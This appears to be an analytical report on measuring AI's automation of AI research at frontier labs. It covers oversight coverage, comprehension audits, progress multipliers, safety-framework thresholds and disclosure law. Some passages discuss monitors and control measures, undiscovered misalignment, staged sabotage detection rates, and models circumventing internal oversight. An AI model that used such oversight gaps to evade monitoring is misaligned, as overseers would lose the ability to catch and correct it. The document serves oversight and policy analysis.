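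A safeguard may also fail to run. *AI Agent Security & Supply Chain* (2026), a blog's summary of Anthropic's August risk report, describes a classifier meant to block dangerous biological content. From May 2025 to April 2026, it never ran on a system that collected feedback from contractors. The lapse involved about 50,000 people and 133 million conversations. A setting intended for internal testing had turned off both the blocking and the records that would have alerted reviewers. Anthropic later used Claude to scan the saved conversations, and people checked 62 that it flagged as high-risk. They found no misuse that gave an attacker practical help.

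This failure concerned misuse by people rather than research by agents, but any control on a permission list could fail the same way. A count of the conversations the classifier had checked would have been zero, and somebody might have noticed that within days.

### AI's part in major decisions

Permission lists cover what agents may do, but an agent can also shape a decision that a person formally makes. Chan and colleagues suggest adding a short survey to the approval process for major decisions, such as launching a training run or dividing computing power among teams. Staff would say whether AI produced the options, analysed the data, drafted the memo or made a recommendation they adopted largely unchanged. They would also rate how crucial AI was and describe how they checked its work. These answers are subjective, and people may play down AI's role to protect their reputations.

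OpenAI says that people still decide whether to "scale, pause, or deploy systems". This is an important commitment, but OpenAI could keep it even if agents did nearly all the work leading up to each decision. Suppose an agent reduces 40 proposed experiments to three and a researcher picks one, without anyone having considered the other 37. The company could have researchers read a random sample of the proposals the agent rejected and count how many they would have kept.

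One test of human oversight would be to have people write down their own choice before they see an agent's recommendation, in a random sample of decisions. If they often change their minds afterwards but can't explain why, the agent probably has more influence than the formal record suggests. This would be a better test than counting how often people follow the agent's advice, because they might follow it in 49 cases out of 50 simply because it is good.

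### What Anthropic has disclosed

In September 2026 Anthropic made its ability to oversee agents and intervene in their actions one of three measurements of AI development, along with AI's share of research and the allocation of computing power. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, explains that agents now delegate dozens of tasks to other agents. A person who approves the original request may therefore never see most of the work that follows.

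Anthropic's August risk report separates monitoring that happens after an agent has acted from measures that can block an action, including review of code changes, classifiers, and sandboxes, which are restricted environments that limit what an agent can reach. Monitoring could cover every session and still detect the deletion of a dataset too late to prevent it. Knowing what share of risky actions a control can stop in advance, and how long people take to respond to the rest, would help outsiders.

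Anthropic thinks these safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from most reversible threats if the misalignment is already known or appears only in certain situations. It calls prevention only "somewhat likely" if the misalignment is severe, affects a model's behaviour everywhere and hasn't been discovered, though it considers such misalignment very unlikely. These are overall judgements about risk, so they can't replace figures on how much work people check.

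### Testing whether people understand the work

Bodkin and colleagues point out that none of the figures from Anthropic or OpenAI measure whether staff understand what they are building. When Claude "leads" a task, a person can approve the result without understanding it. One Anthropic employee said of days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." Relying on AI may also reduce people's capacity for oversight. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers who used AI while learning a new programming library ended up worse at understanding and debugging code.

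The comprehension audit, proposed in October 2026, resembles the oral defence of a thesis. Ideally, outside experts would work inside the company for months, with access to its code, plans and documents. They would select a completed experiment, a change to the training method or some other meaningful piece of work, regardless of how many agents had contributed to it. They would choose some pieces at random and others because of warning signs, such as unusually little review.

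The auditors first study the work without telling the people responsible. They then call a meeting at short notice, lasting perhaps 90 minutes, and ask the team how the work was designed, what could make it fail and why the team made its main choices. Team members can use AI to find and display material, but not to analyse it or produce answers. At least one person has to be able to answer on each important aspect. The required depth varies:

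- The team needs a thorough understanding of the design, the behaviour of the code and the research process.
- It needs good familiarity with the findings and how it analysed them.
- It doesn't have to explain why a model behaves as it does beyond what the field in general understands.

A team can pass, pass on condition that it fills certain gaps by a deadline, or fail. After a failure, the company has to stop developing that work and pause any release that depends on it, including internal releases, until the team demonstrates that it understands the work. After repeated failures, a unit loses its authority to release anything and has to withdraw the affected releases. An appeal doesn't lift the restrictions, and a team that doesn't hold the meeting in time has to pause its work. Individuals face no penalty, partly so that they have less reason to hide what they don't know.

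Bodkin and colleagues argue that earlier metrics give no clear point at which to stop. Nobody has established that a company should halt a training run when review coverage falls below 60%, or when 3% of changes have defects. An audit at least comes with a consequence the company has accepted in advance.

### Cost, gaming and how much understanding is enough

If each randomly chosen piece of work has a probability f of failing, the chance that n audits find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. With a failure rate of 25%, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding one. With a rate of 5%, it takes 90 audits to reach the same chance. Even if 17 audits in a row find no failures, up to 16% of the company's work could still fail, at the 95% confidence level. These figures hold only if auditors recognise every failure. If they recognise only half, a company with a 25% failure rate needs 35 audits instead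 of 17 for a 99% chance of finding a failure.

Bodkin and colleagues propose a three-month trial with 22 audits, which would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, excluding training and setting up access. That is about 45 auditor hours and seven staff hours per audit. A company that wanted 17 audits a quarter in each of ten units would need about 15 full-time auditors with expertise close to that of its own researchers, and few such people work outside the companies. The estimate also leaves out the time staff would spend learning enough about their agents' work to pass, which would probably exceed the time spent on the audits themselves. If people have to understand everything important before it goes ahead, agents can produce useful work only as fast as people can absorb it. That limit is largely the purpose of the proposal, but it also gives a company in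 a close race a strong reason to weaken the standard.

Staff might also cram before an audit or rehearse answers that an AI system wrote. Short notice and unplanned follow-up questions make this harder. The auditors also look for evidence that the team members understood the work when they approved it, such as design notes and records of decisions. This evidence is weaker than it used to be because an agent can write convincing notes while it does the work. The auditors could also ask the team to predict what would happen if one part of the experiment changed, which would be harder to prepare for.

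The proposal is least convincing on how much understanding is enough to pass. The consequences of failing are clear, but the line between passing and failing depends on how auditors interpret terms such as "significant" gaps and "important" components. Auditors therefore have to make much the same judgement that the earlier metrics left open, though they judge one piece of work at a time, with the people responsible present. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that their grading rules need testing, and they want auditors in the trial to grade separately and agree at least 90% of the time.

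Agreement between two auditors would show that the rules are clear, but both could still overlook what matters. A trial in which every team passed would also be hard to interpret, because the staff might understand their work well or the audits might be too easy. To find out, a company could plant a serious flaw in a copy of each team's work and see whether the teams that pass are better at finding it. It could also check whether work that passes has fewer defects later. A team that fully understood a bad decision would still pass, because the audit does not mark people down for poor scientific judgement.

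## Comparing the metrics with one another

A company can test an audit by planting a flaw in a piece of work and checking whether the audit finds it. Measures of the pace of research can't be tested this way, because nobody knows the true pace to compare them with. Measuring how much AI speeds up Anthropic's progress would require observing the same company over the same months without AI. Rival companies can't serve as the comparison because they use AI too, and neither can the Anthropic of 2023, which had fewer people, fewer chips and different methods. The true size of the oversight gap is also unknown, because nobody can count the errors that every reviewer missed.

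Even a precisely defined metric can be hard to measure. METR's pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) expresses the progress between two models as growth in "effective compute". This growth is the factor by which the older model's developers would have had to increase their computing power to match the newer model with the algorithms of their own time, given about three months to adapt. If the newer model used twice the compute, and its algorithms needed half as much for the same performance, effective compute grew fourfold. But to confirm a hundredfold increase, a company would have to train a model with outdated algorithms and a hundred times the older model's compute, so in practice it has to extrapolate.

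Chan and colleagues recommend combining metrics so that each makes up for the weaknesses of the others, which only works if their weaknesses differ. Even when the true value is unknown, researchers can check whether measures from separate sources agree, whether a measure predicted later results, whether it responds to changes that should affect it, and whether it stays the same when nothing relevant has changed.

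### What each measure implies for 2026

The measures must be in the same unit to be compared, so the last column of this table shows the progress multiplier relative to the same company without AI. For the code and staff figures, it uses Greenblatt's rule, which raises researchers' productivity to the power 0.55 and assumes that computing power for experiments stays the same.

| Measure | 2026 figure | Implied productivity of researchers | Implied progress multiplier |
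|---|---|---|---|
| AI share of merged code, Anthropic | 80% | 1 to 2.2 times | 1 to 1.6 |
| Code per engineer, Anthropic | 8 times | 1.6 to 2.8 times | 1.3 to 1.8 |
| Staff estimates, Anthropic, April | 4 times | 4 times | 2.1 |
| Staff estimates, Anthropic, October | 12 times | 12 times | 3.9 |
| Slope of Anthropic's index (AECI) | 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier slope | – | 1.1 to 2.1 |
| Independent discovery (InnovationEval) | 15% of a published method's gain | – | – |

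The low end for code share applies if AI only replaced human typing. The high end applies if people still write as much code as before, so the total is five times as large, and if coding used to take half their time. The range for code per engineer depends on how much of the new code is padding. The calculation for the index attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI, as METR does.

The two code measures and the index are compatible with a multiplier between 1.3 and 1.6. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because ranges this wide would overlap for many true values, and the two code measures rely on the same company's records and the same guess about how long coding used to take. The staff estimates appear to disagree with the other metrics, partly because of how they are converted into multipliers. If labour has a weight of 0.4 instead of 0.55, as Redwood Research's best guess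 implies, the April estimate gives a multiplier of 1.7, well inside the range from the index. The October estimate gives 2.7, which still disagrees with the other metrics.

InnovationEval has no multiplier because no researcher took part. The low score that Owen and Bye reported is mainly evidence against a different claim, that AI could soon do the whole job.

Overseers can use the overlap between two reviewers' findings to estimate how many defects both missed. Suppose one reviewer finds 40 defects in a set of code changes, another independently finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's defects, and so probably found about half of all the defects, which puts the total at about 60. The reviewers found 50 different defects between them, so about ten remain. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way. The estimate is too low if some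 defects are hard for everyone to see, because the two lists then overlap too much. This is especially likely with two AI reviewers built on the same model.

### Known changes and false alarms

Reasoning models are a good test of whether a measure responds to a real change, because their release date is public. OpenAI released the first ones in September 2024, and the Epoch Capabilities Index clearly reflects the change. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the index has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning training.

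The timing and size of the acceleration are less certain. Epoch AI found a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon, starting in October 2024, compared with 90% in its own index. The acceleration in the index also starts in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model came out. Companies may already have improved their methods by then, or the fit may not be precise enough to date an acceleration to within five months. If it isn't, it also can't show whether Anthropic's acceleration began with Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025 or with Mythos Preview about five months later. The two measures also aren't fully independent. Both rely heavily on problems with checkable answers, and researchers design new benchmarks around what current models fail at, so the same flaw could make both trends appear to accelerate.

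Other measures can speed up when nothing relevant has changed. The combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was on course to grow eightfold in 2026 when Todd examined it. The total sped up because Anthropic, which had been growing tenfold a year, came to make up a larger share of it, while OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold. If one company has revenue of $9 billion that grows 3.5-fold each year and another has $1 billion that grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, even though each company's growth rate stays the same. An index that tracks the best model from any company can speed up in a similar way when a faster-improving company takes the lead. Calculating the trend separately for each company avoids this problem.

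Random variation and small differences between versions of a model also affect comparisons over short periods. dprkay noticed that two unreleased models in METR's chart have the same dates as public ones and inferred that each pair shares the same initial training. The scores within each pair differ by 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at Anthropic's recent rate. A difference of that size hardly affects a trend over a year, but it could account for most of the gap between two models released a month apart.

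Staff surveys need a similar check. A company could give half its staff the new model for two weeks and the other half the old one, without telling anyone which they have, then ask everyone how much faster they worked. If people using the old model also reported a large improvement, expectations would explain part of the reported gain. Experienced users might recognise the model from its style, so the survey should also ask them to guess which one they had.

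### Forecasts made before METR's assessment

METR's November assessment gave forecasters a rare chance to compare their predictions with a detailed outside estimate. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and Mowshowitz reports that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration either.

METR's estimate of a doubled pace includes causes other than AI, so it isn't directly comparable with Greenblatt's forecast. The part due to AI corresponds to a multiplier of about 1.7, and METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 times corresponds to about 1.2 to 2.1. Greenblatt's forecast was therefore probably too low, though its upper end is still barely possible. If AI's contribution was growing, a forecast of the year's average should also be lower than an estimate for October.

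Two measures that people had good reason to distrust came closer. Kwa estimated from lines of code that researchers were 2.5 times as productive, which implies a multiplier of 1.7 under Greenblatt's rule. The staff estimate from April implies 1.7 to 2.1. Many readers had dismissed such self-reports. The pseudonymous writer wunan started a discussion about an earlier survey, in which heavy users of Claude gave a median of two times. One argument in that discussion was that if the answers were right, even the most aggressive scenarios had underestimated progress. One participant didn't believe the figure and cited METR's 2025 trial.

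One good match is weak evidence. The staff estimate from October implies a multiplier of at least 2.7, well above METR's range, so the April figure may have been close by luck. Kwa also works with METR, and METR's conclusion is an estimate rather than an observed result. This test gives some reason to take code output more seriously, but not enough to treat it as calibrated.

A clearer test will come in 2027. Mowshowitz reports that Todd extrapolated Anthropic's automation index and found that Claude would lead the company's research by the middle of that year and could be close to fully automating it by the end. If Claude's share of the research rises as projected while capabilities keep improving at the same rate, that share is a poor guide to the pace of progress, at least until no human tasks remain.

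### Why Google reports no significant acceleration

A month before METR published its assessment of Anthropic, Google reached what looks like the opposite conclusion about its own research. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also found that AI was automating some components of the research but that people remained involved.

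Different definitions could explain much of this. "End-to-end" suggests the whole process, so a company could write code ten times faster without meeting that description. A company also might not call a 30% increase "significant", yet METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's acceleration had been only 30%. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published on 30 November, suggests that Google's description of the work would also fit the rest of the industry.

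Google could test this explanation by calculating the slope of its own models' scores before and after October 2025, including unreleased models, with the method METR used. If Google's rate of progress had also doubled, the two companies would be describing similar changes in different words, but if it had barely increased, the changes themselves would be different.

There are signs that the level of automation really does differ between the two companies. Chan and colleagues cite an Alphabet figure that AI generated 50% of new code at Google by early 2026, compared with more than 80% of merged code at Anthropic in May. The dates and definitions don't match, so the difference may be smaller than it looks. To measure it better, both companies could rate a random sample of their research tasks on Epoch AI's automation scale and have the same outside reviewers check the ratings. A large difference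 in automation and a similar difference in slope would support this explanation.

A third possibility is that Google was going through the same change as Anthropic, but later. A new model takes time to affect research because staff have to learn to use it, and the models they then help to build take months to train. dprkay guesses that better pretraining methods take about three to six months longer to show up in finished models than better methods for the later stages. The right comparison would measure each company's progress from the date when most of its researchers first had an agent of a given ability. If Google's progress hadn't sped up a year after that date, although Anthropic's had, delay would be an unlikely explanation.

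On 29 November, Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor behind the company's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article describes AI that helps scientists design, train, debug and improve its successors, which is far from full recursive self-improvement and compatible with the October findings. His statement could also mean that research sped up after the October report, but the faster release schedule that the article mentions doesn't show whether it did.

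Anthropic might also be the unusual case for reasons unrelated to agents. Its acceleration may be, as nostalgebraist suspects, a late version of the speedup OpenAI got from reasoning training in 2024. If so, Google could have had the same speedup earlier and be correct in seeing no new one. Testing this would require each company to publish when it expanded reasoning training and how much of each model's improvement came from it. Even that would leave some uncertainty, because agents may have built many of the training tasks.

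Differences in definition seem the most likely explanation for much of the conflict and would be the easiest to rule out. The other explanations could also be true.

### Studies that could supply a comparison

The most direct way to approximate a comparison company without AI is to give some researchers less AI than others. When a new model is ready for internal use, a company could draw lots to decide which teams get it immediately and which wait six weeks. Suppose the company has 1,000 researchers and the new model makes them 20% more productive than the old one. If half of them wait, the company loses about 600 researcher-weeks of work, worth roughly $12 million if a researcher costs $1 million a year. The extra cost would be much lower if the company already planned to introduce the model in stages, because it would only have to randomise the order.

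Such a study would need many teams. If the standard deviation of output across teams is about half the average, an experiment with 25 teams in each group could reliably detect only differences of about 40% or more. Adjusting for each team's past output might reduce that to about 25%. The study would also measure the gain from one model to the next, not the gain over having no AI. Six weeks is too short for most of the effect on future models to appear.

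Sharing computing power between the groups in a study can make a new model seem more useful than it is. Suppose two groups of teams share enough chips for 100 experiments a week, and each normally runs 50. One group gets the new model, prepares its experiments faster and runs 70, which leaves room for only 30 from the other group. The first group now runs 2.3 times as many experiments as the second, but the company's total is still 100. To avoid this, the company would have to give each group a fixed share of the chips during the study.

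Outages are easier to study because the disruption has already happened. Analysts would need perhaps a few weeks to compare code changes, experiments and requests for help before, during and after each one. But researchers can postpone work until the agents return. If they normally merge 100 changes a day, then merge 30 during a one-day outage and 150 the day after, the outage day alone suggests that AI more than triples their output. Over the two days, they merged only 10% fewer changes than usual. Neither figure shows what would happen if the agents were gone for a year. An outage may also coincide with a wider fault that stops experiments, and a shutdown after a security incident, like OpenAI's in July, changes too many other things for analysts to isolate the effect of the agents.

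A team that gave up AI for several months couldn't postpone its work in this way. If AI makes researchers 2.5 times as productive, a team without it produces 40% of its usual output. Ten teams of ten people would lose 15 researcher-years over three months, or about $15 million on the same assumption about costs. The company would have to choose the teams at random and set their projects beforehand. Otherwise, refusals and withheld tasks would spoil the experiment, as they did METR's second trial.

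This comparison would still have errors in both directions. The researchers may have lost practice at coding by hand, and agents may have filled the codebase with work that is hard to follow without them, so the team could do worse than if AI had never arrived. But the team would also still benefit from tools that colleagues had built with AI. Three months is also too short to judge research whose benefits appear after a year.

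Registering predictions in advance would take only a few days of staff time. Before each new model, people who rely on different metrics would write down their predictions for the index slope, the share of work that AI leads and the rate of defects in AI-generated work six months later. They would also have to name a result that would count against their metric. If each of 20 forecasters has a 10% chance of being right by luck, there is an 88% chance that at least one will be, so a single round is weak evidence. The company should score outsiders separately from staff who have seen unreleased models or can influence the result.

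Randomised introductions of new models, with registered predictions, look like the best place to start. They fit into what companies already do, and a company could repeat them with every new model to make the results more precise. Having some teams work without AI would answer the larger question better, but it would be too burdensome for most companies to do often.

### When a metric becomes a target

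Even a metric that passes these checks may become uninformative once people have a reason to change its value. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down when somebody uses it for control. Lines of code once gave some indication of how much work an engineer had done because writing them took effort. If a company starts to reward lines of code, and agents can produce them with almost no effort, one team may double its count by padding its code while another does the same research without padding. The company can't use records from before the reward to correct the comparison, because the relationship between lines of code and research has changed.

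A metric can also become misleading when nobody tries to cheat. Suppose a company trains 20 versions of a model that are all equally good, measures each on an index with a typical error of two points, and releases the one with the highest score. Because this selects for lucky errors, the released model's score will on average be almost four points too high, which is equivalent to about seven weeks of Anthropic's recent progress. Testing that model again on fresh questions would remove most of the error.

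Whether a company has reason to report a large or a small speedup depends on who will see the figure. Investors may welcome evidence that AI is speeding up a company's research, while a government might respond to the same evidence by restricting the company. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR began its assessment, as Chan and Huamani point out. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times under different analysis choices, so if a rule applied at two times, a company could land on either side of it without publishing a false number, just by choosing among methods that experts consider reasonable. Whoever sets such a limit would need to fix the models, dates and statistical method before seeing the scores.

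Targets for oversight can do more damage because people can often meet them by looking less carefully. A team that has to reduce its defect count can search less thoroughly, and one that has to review 90% of changes can spend less time on each. Reviewers who earn a bonus for catching planted errors may learn what those look like and neglect other errors. A company could reduce this risk by keeping some checks out of its targets and not telling reviewers what those checks cover. If review coverage rose from 60% to 90% while random inspections kept finding the same number of serious defects per thousand changes, the additional reviews would be doing little good.

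## Thresholds, reporting and outside verification

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have already tied decisions to measurements of automation. Each publishes a safety framework, a policy that describes levels of AI capability and what the company will do when its models reach them. All three cover AI research automation, but they define their levels so differently that the same pace of research could be past one company's threshold and far short of another's.

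### What counts as crossing a threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is voluntary, and its current version took effect on 8 July. In February the company relied mainly on a staff survey about whether a model could do an entry-level researcher's job. It has since updated its threshold for automation to "a doubling of the pace of progress", according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

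The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career research engineer would have in 2024. The "Critical" level is full automation of AI research, which could be shown by a superhuman research agent, or by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeping up that pace for several months. OpenAI would then halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

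The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has one level for acceleration and another for automation. The company reaches the first when its use of AI has made progress substantially faster than historical rates, and the second when AI could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar total cost.

| Company and level | Condition | Measurement needed |
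|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI-assisted research doubles the pace of progress | Progress multiplier, with an estimate of AI's share |
| OpenAI, High | AI is worth a mid-career engineer to every researcher | Output of researchers with AI and of researchers with a human assistant |
| OpenAI, Critical | Superhuman research agent, or a new generation in a fifth of the 2024 time | Tests against the best researchers, or dates of comparable models |
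| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Progress is substantially faster than historical rates | Slope of a capabilities index over several years |
| Google DeepMind, automation | AI could replace any team at similar cost | Results and full costs of AI-only and human teams |

OpenAI's Critical level is much further off than Anthropic's doubling. OpenAI's example is a generation of improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, completed in four weeks. On Anthropic's index, o3 scored 6.5 points above o1, and a gain of that size every four weeks would come to about 85 points a year. The steepest recent rate in Kaplan's figures was 47 points a year.

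The High level is closer but harder to test. The ideal experiment would compare researchers who have AI with researchers who each have a human engineer and only the tools of 2024. METR's second trial suggests that few people would agree to join the group limited to 2024 tools. Testing for Google DeepMind's acceleration level requires only an index and a reference period. However, the company puts no number on "substantially", so outsiders cannot check its October finding of no significant acceleration against its policy. Limits on a property of the model, such as the perplexity limits OpenAI has proposed, are easier to apply but do not depend on how much of the research AI did.

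### Anthropic and the factor of two

Anthropic stated in its public risk report of August 2026 that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", although METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one private indicator. SiliconANGLE reports that the company was less confident of its answer than it had been in its previous assessment. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

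METR agreed with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. These judgements are compatible because an early warning should come while the risk is still low. For the same reason, the difference between 1.97 and 2 mattered little for safety in August, even though it mattered a lot for whether Anthropic had to declare the threshold met.

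"Doubling the pace" can also refer to several quantities. METR later estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI was responsible for 80% of the increase. The multiplier is 2 relative to the earlier pace, or 1.8 if only AI's part of the increase counts. It is about 1.7 relative to the pace the company would achieve today without AI. Cotra, quoted by Mowshowitz, concluded from METR's assessment and Anthropic's policy that the threshold seemed to have been crossed already. Someone using either of the lower figures could accept all of METR's estimates and conclude that it had not been crossed.

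In November, Anthropic changed its position on whether it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the change through the documents for the company's share sale. In an amended prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In a second amendment, on 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build rather than on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, it had written that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

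Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the system card covers one model while the amendment concerns the expected course of the company's research. But this threshold is hard to apply one model at a time, because the pace of progress depends on a whole research programme, and a new model has had almost no time to affect it. If staff start using a model in October and the successors they build with it are ready in April, nobody can observe its full effect in November. Assessors who wait for observed results will therefore tend to find that the newest model has not crossed the threshold.

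Using forecasts removes that delay but makes the decision harder to check, because outsiders can't see the forecast or the data behind it. Anthropic could give reviewers its forecast for each future model on a fixed date, and once the model existed, they could publish how accurate the forecast was. A company that repeatedly forecast too little acceleration would then have to justify its next forecast.

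### When the uncertainty spans the threshold

Suppose an estimated progress multiplier has a typical error of about 20%. The 95% range around an estimate of 1.97 then runs from 1.3 to 2.9, which is close to the range METR said would not surprise it. If the company has no other information, the chance that the true multiplier is above 2 rises smoothly with the estimate, while a rule that applies at 2 changes all at once:

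| Estimated multiplier | Chance that the true figure is above 2 | Does a threshold at 2 apply? |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 8% | No |
| 1.75 | 25% | No |
| 1.97 | 47% | No |
| 2.03 | 53% | Yes |
| 2.5 | 87% | Yes |

With a threshold of two, estimates of 1.97 and 2.03 are practically the same evidence, but only the second triggers a response. A company could also truthfully describe estimates of 1.5 and 1.97 as "not yet a factor of two", even though they are very different evidence.

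A better rule would weigh the harm done by each kind of mistake. If missing a real doubling would do four times as much harm as responding to a false one, the company should respond once the chance of a doubling passes 20%. With a typical error of 20%, that happens at an estimate of about 1.7. If better data cut the error to 10%, the company could wait until the estimate reached 1.84. This rule gives the company a reason to measure well, whereas a simple threshold at 2 lets it use its own uncertainty as a reason to wait.

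Random error can also cause false alarms when a company measures repeatedly. If the true multiplier stays at 1.8 and the company makes four independent estimates a year, the chance that at least one will be above 2 is about three in four. Requiring two high estimates in a row lowers the chance of a false alarm to about one in five, but it delays the response to a real doubling by at least three months. It also doesn't reduce errors that affect every estimate equally, such as those from a poor choice of index.

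The company could instead increase its response in steps. It might bring in outside reviewers when the chance of a doubling reached 20%, move researchers and chips to oversight at 50%, and delay its next large training run at 80%. With a 20% error, those steps correspond to estimated multipliers of about 1.7, 2.0 and 2.4. A dispute over whether the multiplier was 1.97 or 2.03 would matter less, because the reviewers would already be at work.

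Delays in reporting can matter as much as errors. Anthropic's report described models from mid-July and came out on 14 August. If the multiplier was rising by one a year, it would have gone from 1.97 to 2 in 11 days, and would have reached about 2.05 when the report was published saying it was below two.

### Who should report what

A threshold is useful to outsiders only if somebody tells them where the company stands. Chan and colleagues divide that work among companies, governments and third parties such as nonprofit research organisations, and suggest where each should begin:

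| Who | Task | Where to start |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Compare the automation of safety and capabilities research | Tests on research tasks, staff surveys |
| Companies | Track the effects on oversight | AI's part in major decisions, researcher time, permission lists |
| Companies | Track the extent of automation | Headcount, distribution of compute, capital share |
| Governments | Build systems for confidential reporting | AI's part in major decisions, subversion incidents, distribution of compute, capital share |
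| Third parties | Estimate metrics from public sources | Distribution of compute, headcount |
| Third parties | Provide tools and surveys | Time-tracking software, questions on productivity and major decisions |

The case for confidential reporting is that companies are least willing to publish some of the most useful figures. Chan and colleagues rate the sensitivity of benchmark results and staff surveys as low. They rate defects in AI-generated work and attempts by AI to subvert research as moderate to high, because publication could damage confidence in a company or reveal its weaknesses. They rate AI's part in major decisions as high, because publishing it would reveal strategy. If companies choose what to publish, the public will therefore learn much more about how much work AI does than about how well people supervise it. The disclosures so far fit that pattern. OpenAI and Anthropic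 have released figures on code, agents and experiments, but no comparable series on defects broken down by the level of review the work received.

Voluntary publication can also make a whole industry look better than it is. If monitoring at five companies catches 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of staged sabotage, and only the best two publish their rates, the published average is 80% while the true average is 50%. Chan and colleagues think companies with strong benchmark scores or detection rates are likely to advertise them, and a company that has fallen behind on compute efficiency may prefer not to reveal it.

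Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could collect figures in confidence and release industry totals or averages. This protects individual companies reasonably well if enough of them take part. With only two, each could work out its rival's figure by subtracting its own from the total. The greater problem for thresholds is that an average can hide one company's high figure. If five companies have progress multipliers of 1.1, 1.1, 1.2, 1.2 and 2.4, the average is only 1.4. A government could also publish the highest figure, or state that one company in five was above 2. Outsiders might guess which company it was, but they would not learn how it reached that figure.

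### What laws and agreements require

California already has a version of this arrangement. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies most fully to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a safety framework that covers, among other things, the risk that a model used inside the company gets around its oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The public cannot obtain these summaries and incident reports through records requests, but from 2027 the office must publish anonymised, aggregated information about incidents each year.

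The act does not require companies to disclose how much of their research AI does or how quickly their models are improving. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. A statement like "not yet by a factor of 2" would be hard to challenge under this rule, because it would be accurate even if the actual factor were 1.97.

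Faster research may also weaken the act's definition of a frontier model. Anthropic disclosed in December that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 each took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. This figure is not exactly comparable with the act's threshold, which also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. But if compute efficiency triples each year, training a model that takes 10^26 operations today will take about a ninth as many in two years. A company that successfully automated its research could therefore train increasingly capable models that would not count as frontier models unless the definition were updated.

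The nearest federal deadline comes from a voluntary agreement. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, at least a month after the companies choose their auditors. An auditor trained in corporate controls could confirm that every code change has a recorded approval, but would need research expertise to tell whether the approvals reflect meaningful review. Comprehension audits would go further by requiring a team that failed one to stop work.

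Members of Congress have also put forward three major proposals, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). They differ in when the government would get its information:

- The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. That may be too late to affect automation, because staff can use a model for research months before its release, or without ever releasing it.
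- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies, where they could see such models in use. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.
- The revised FRONTIER Act would set up evaluations but no binding federal safety standards.

A limit on growth would need an official measure of the pace of progress and fixed rules about which models count and which period to compare them with. The government would also have to fix the statistical method, since METR's estimate for Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on one assumption about task difficulty. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. At twice the earlier pace, a company would make three years' worth of progress in that time.

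OpenAI has called for tracking to be mandatory. For now, it publishes its own figures voluntarily, and it says it will change its approach as its measurements improve, while protecting security and proprietary information. Switching methods can create or hide a change in the trend, even when the new method is better. A reporting rule could require companies to calculate both the old and the new version of a metric for at least one overlapping period, so that readers could distinguish real changes from those caused by the new method.

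### Secrecy and public checking

Anthropic redacted most of METR's key evidence on the grounds that the details could help other developers move faster. This argument has some merit even for people who care only about safety, because publishing a training method that speeds up one company could speed up all of them. It is strongest for algorithms, the causes of bottlenecks and plans for future models. It is much weaker for the share of AI-generated changes that people review, or the number of serious defects found within 90 days, because these figures might embarrass a company but would hardly help a rival train a better model.

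An outside reviewer can check sensitive evidence without publishing it, but the terms of the review matter a great deal. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during the publication process. For the November assessment, METR had stronger publication rights, but it also saw far more and had to omit most of its best evidence. The amount of redaction is therefore a poor measure of a company's openness, because a reviewer who sees little valuable evidence will have little to remove.

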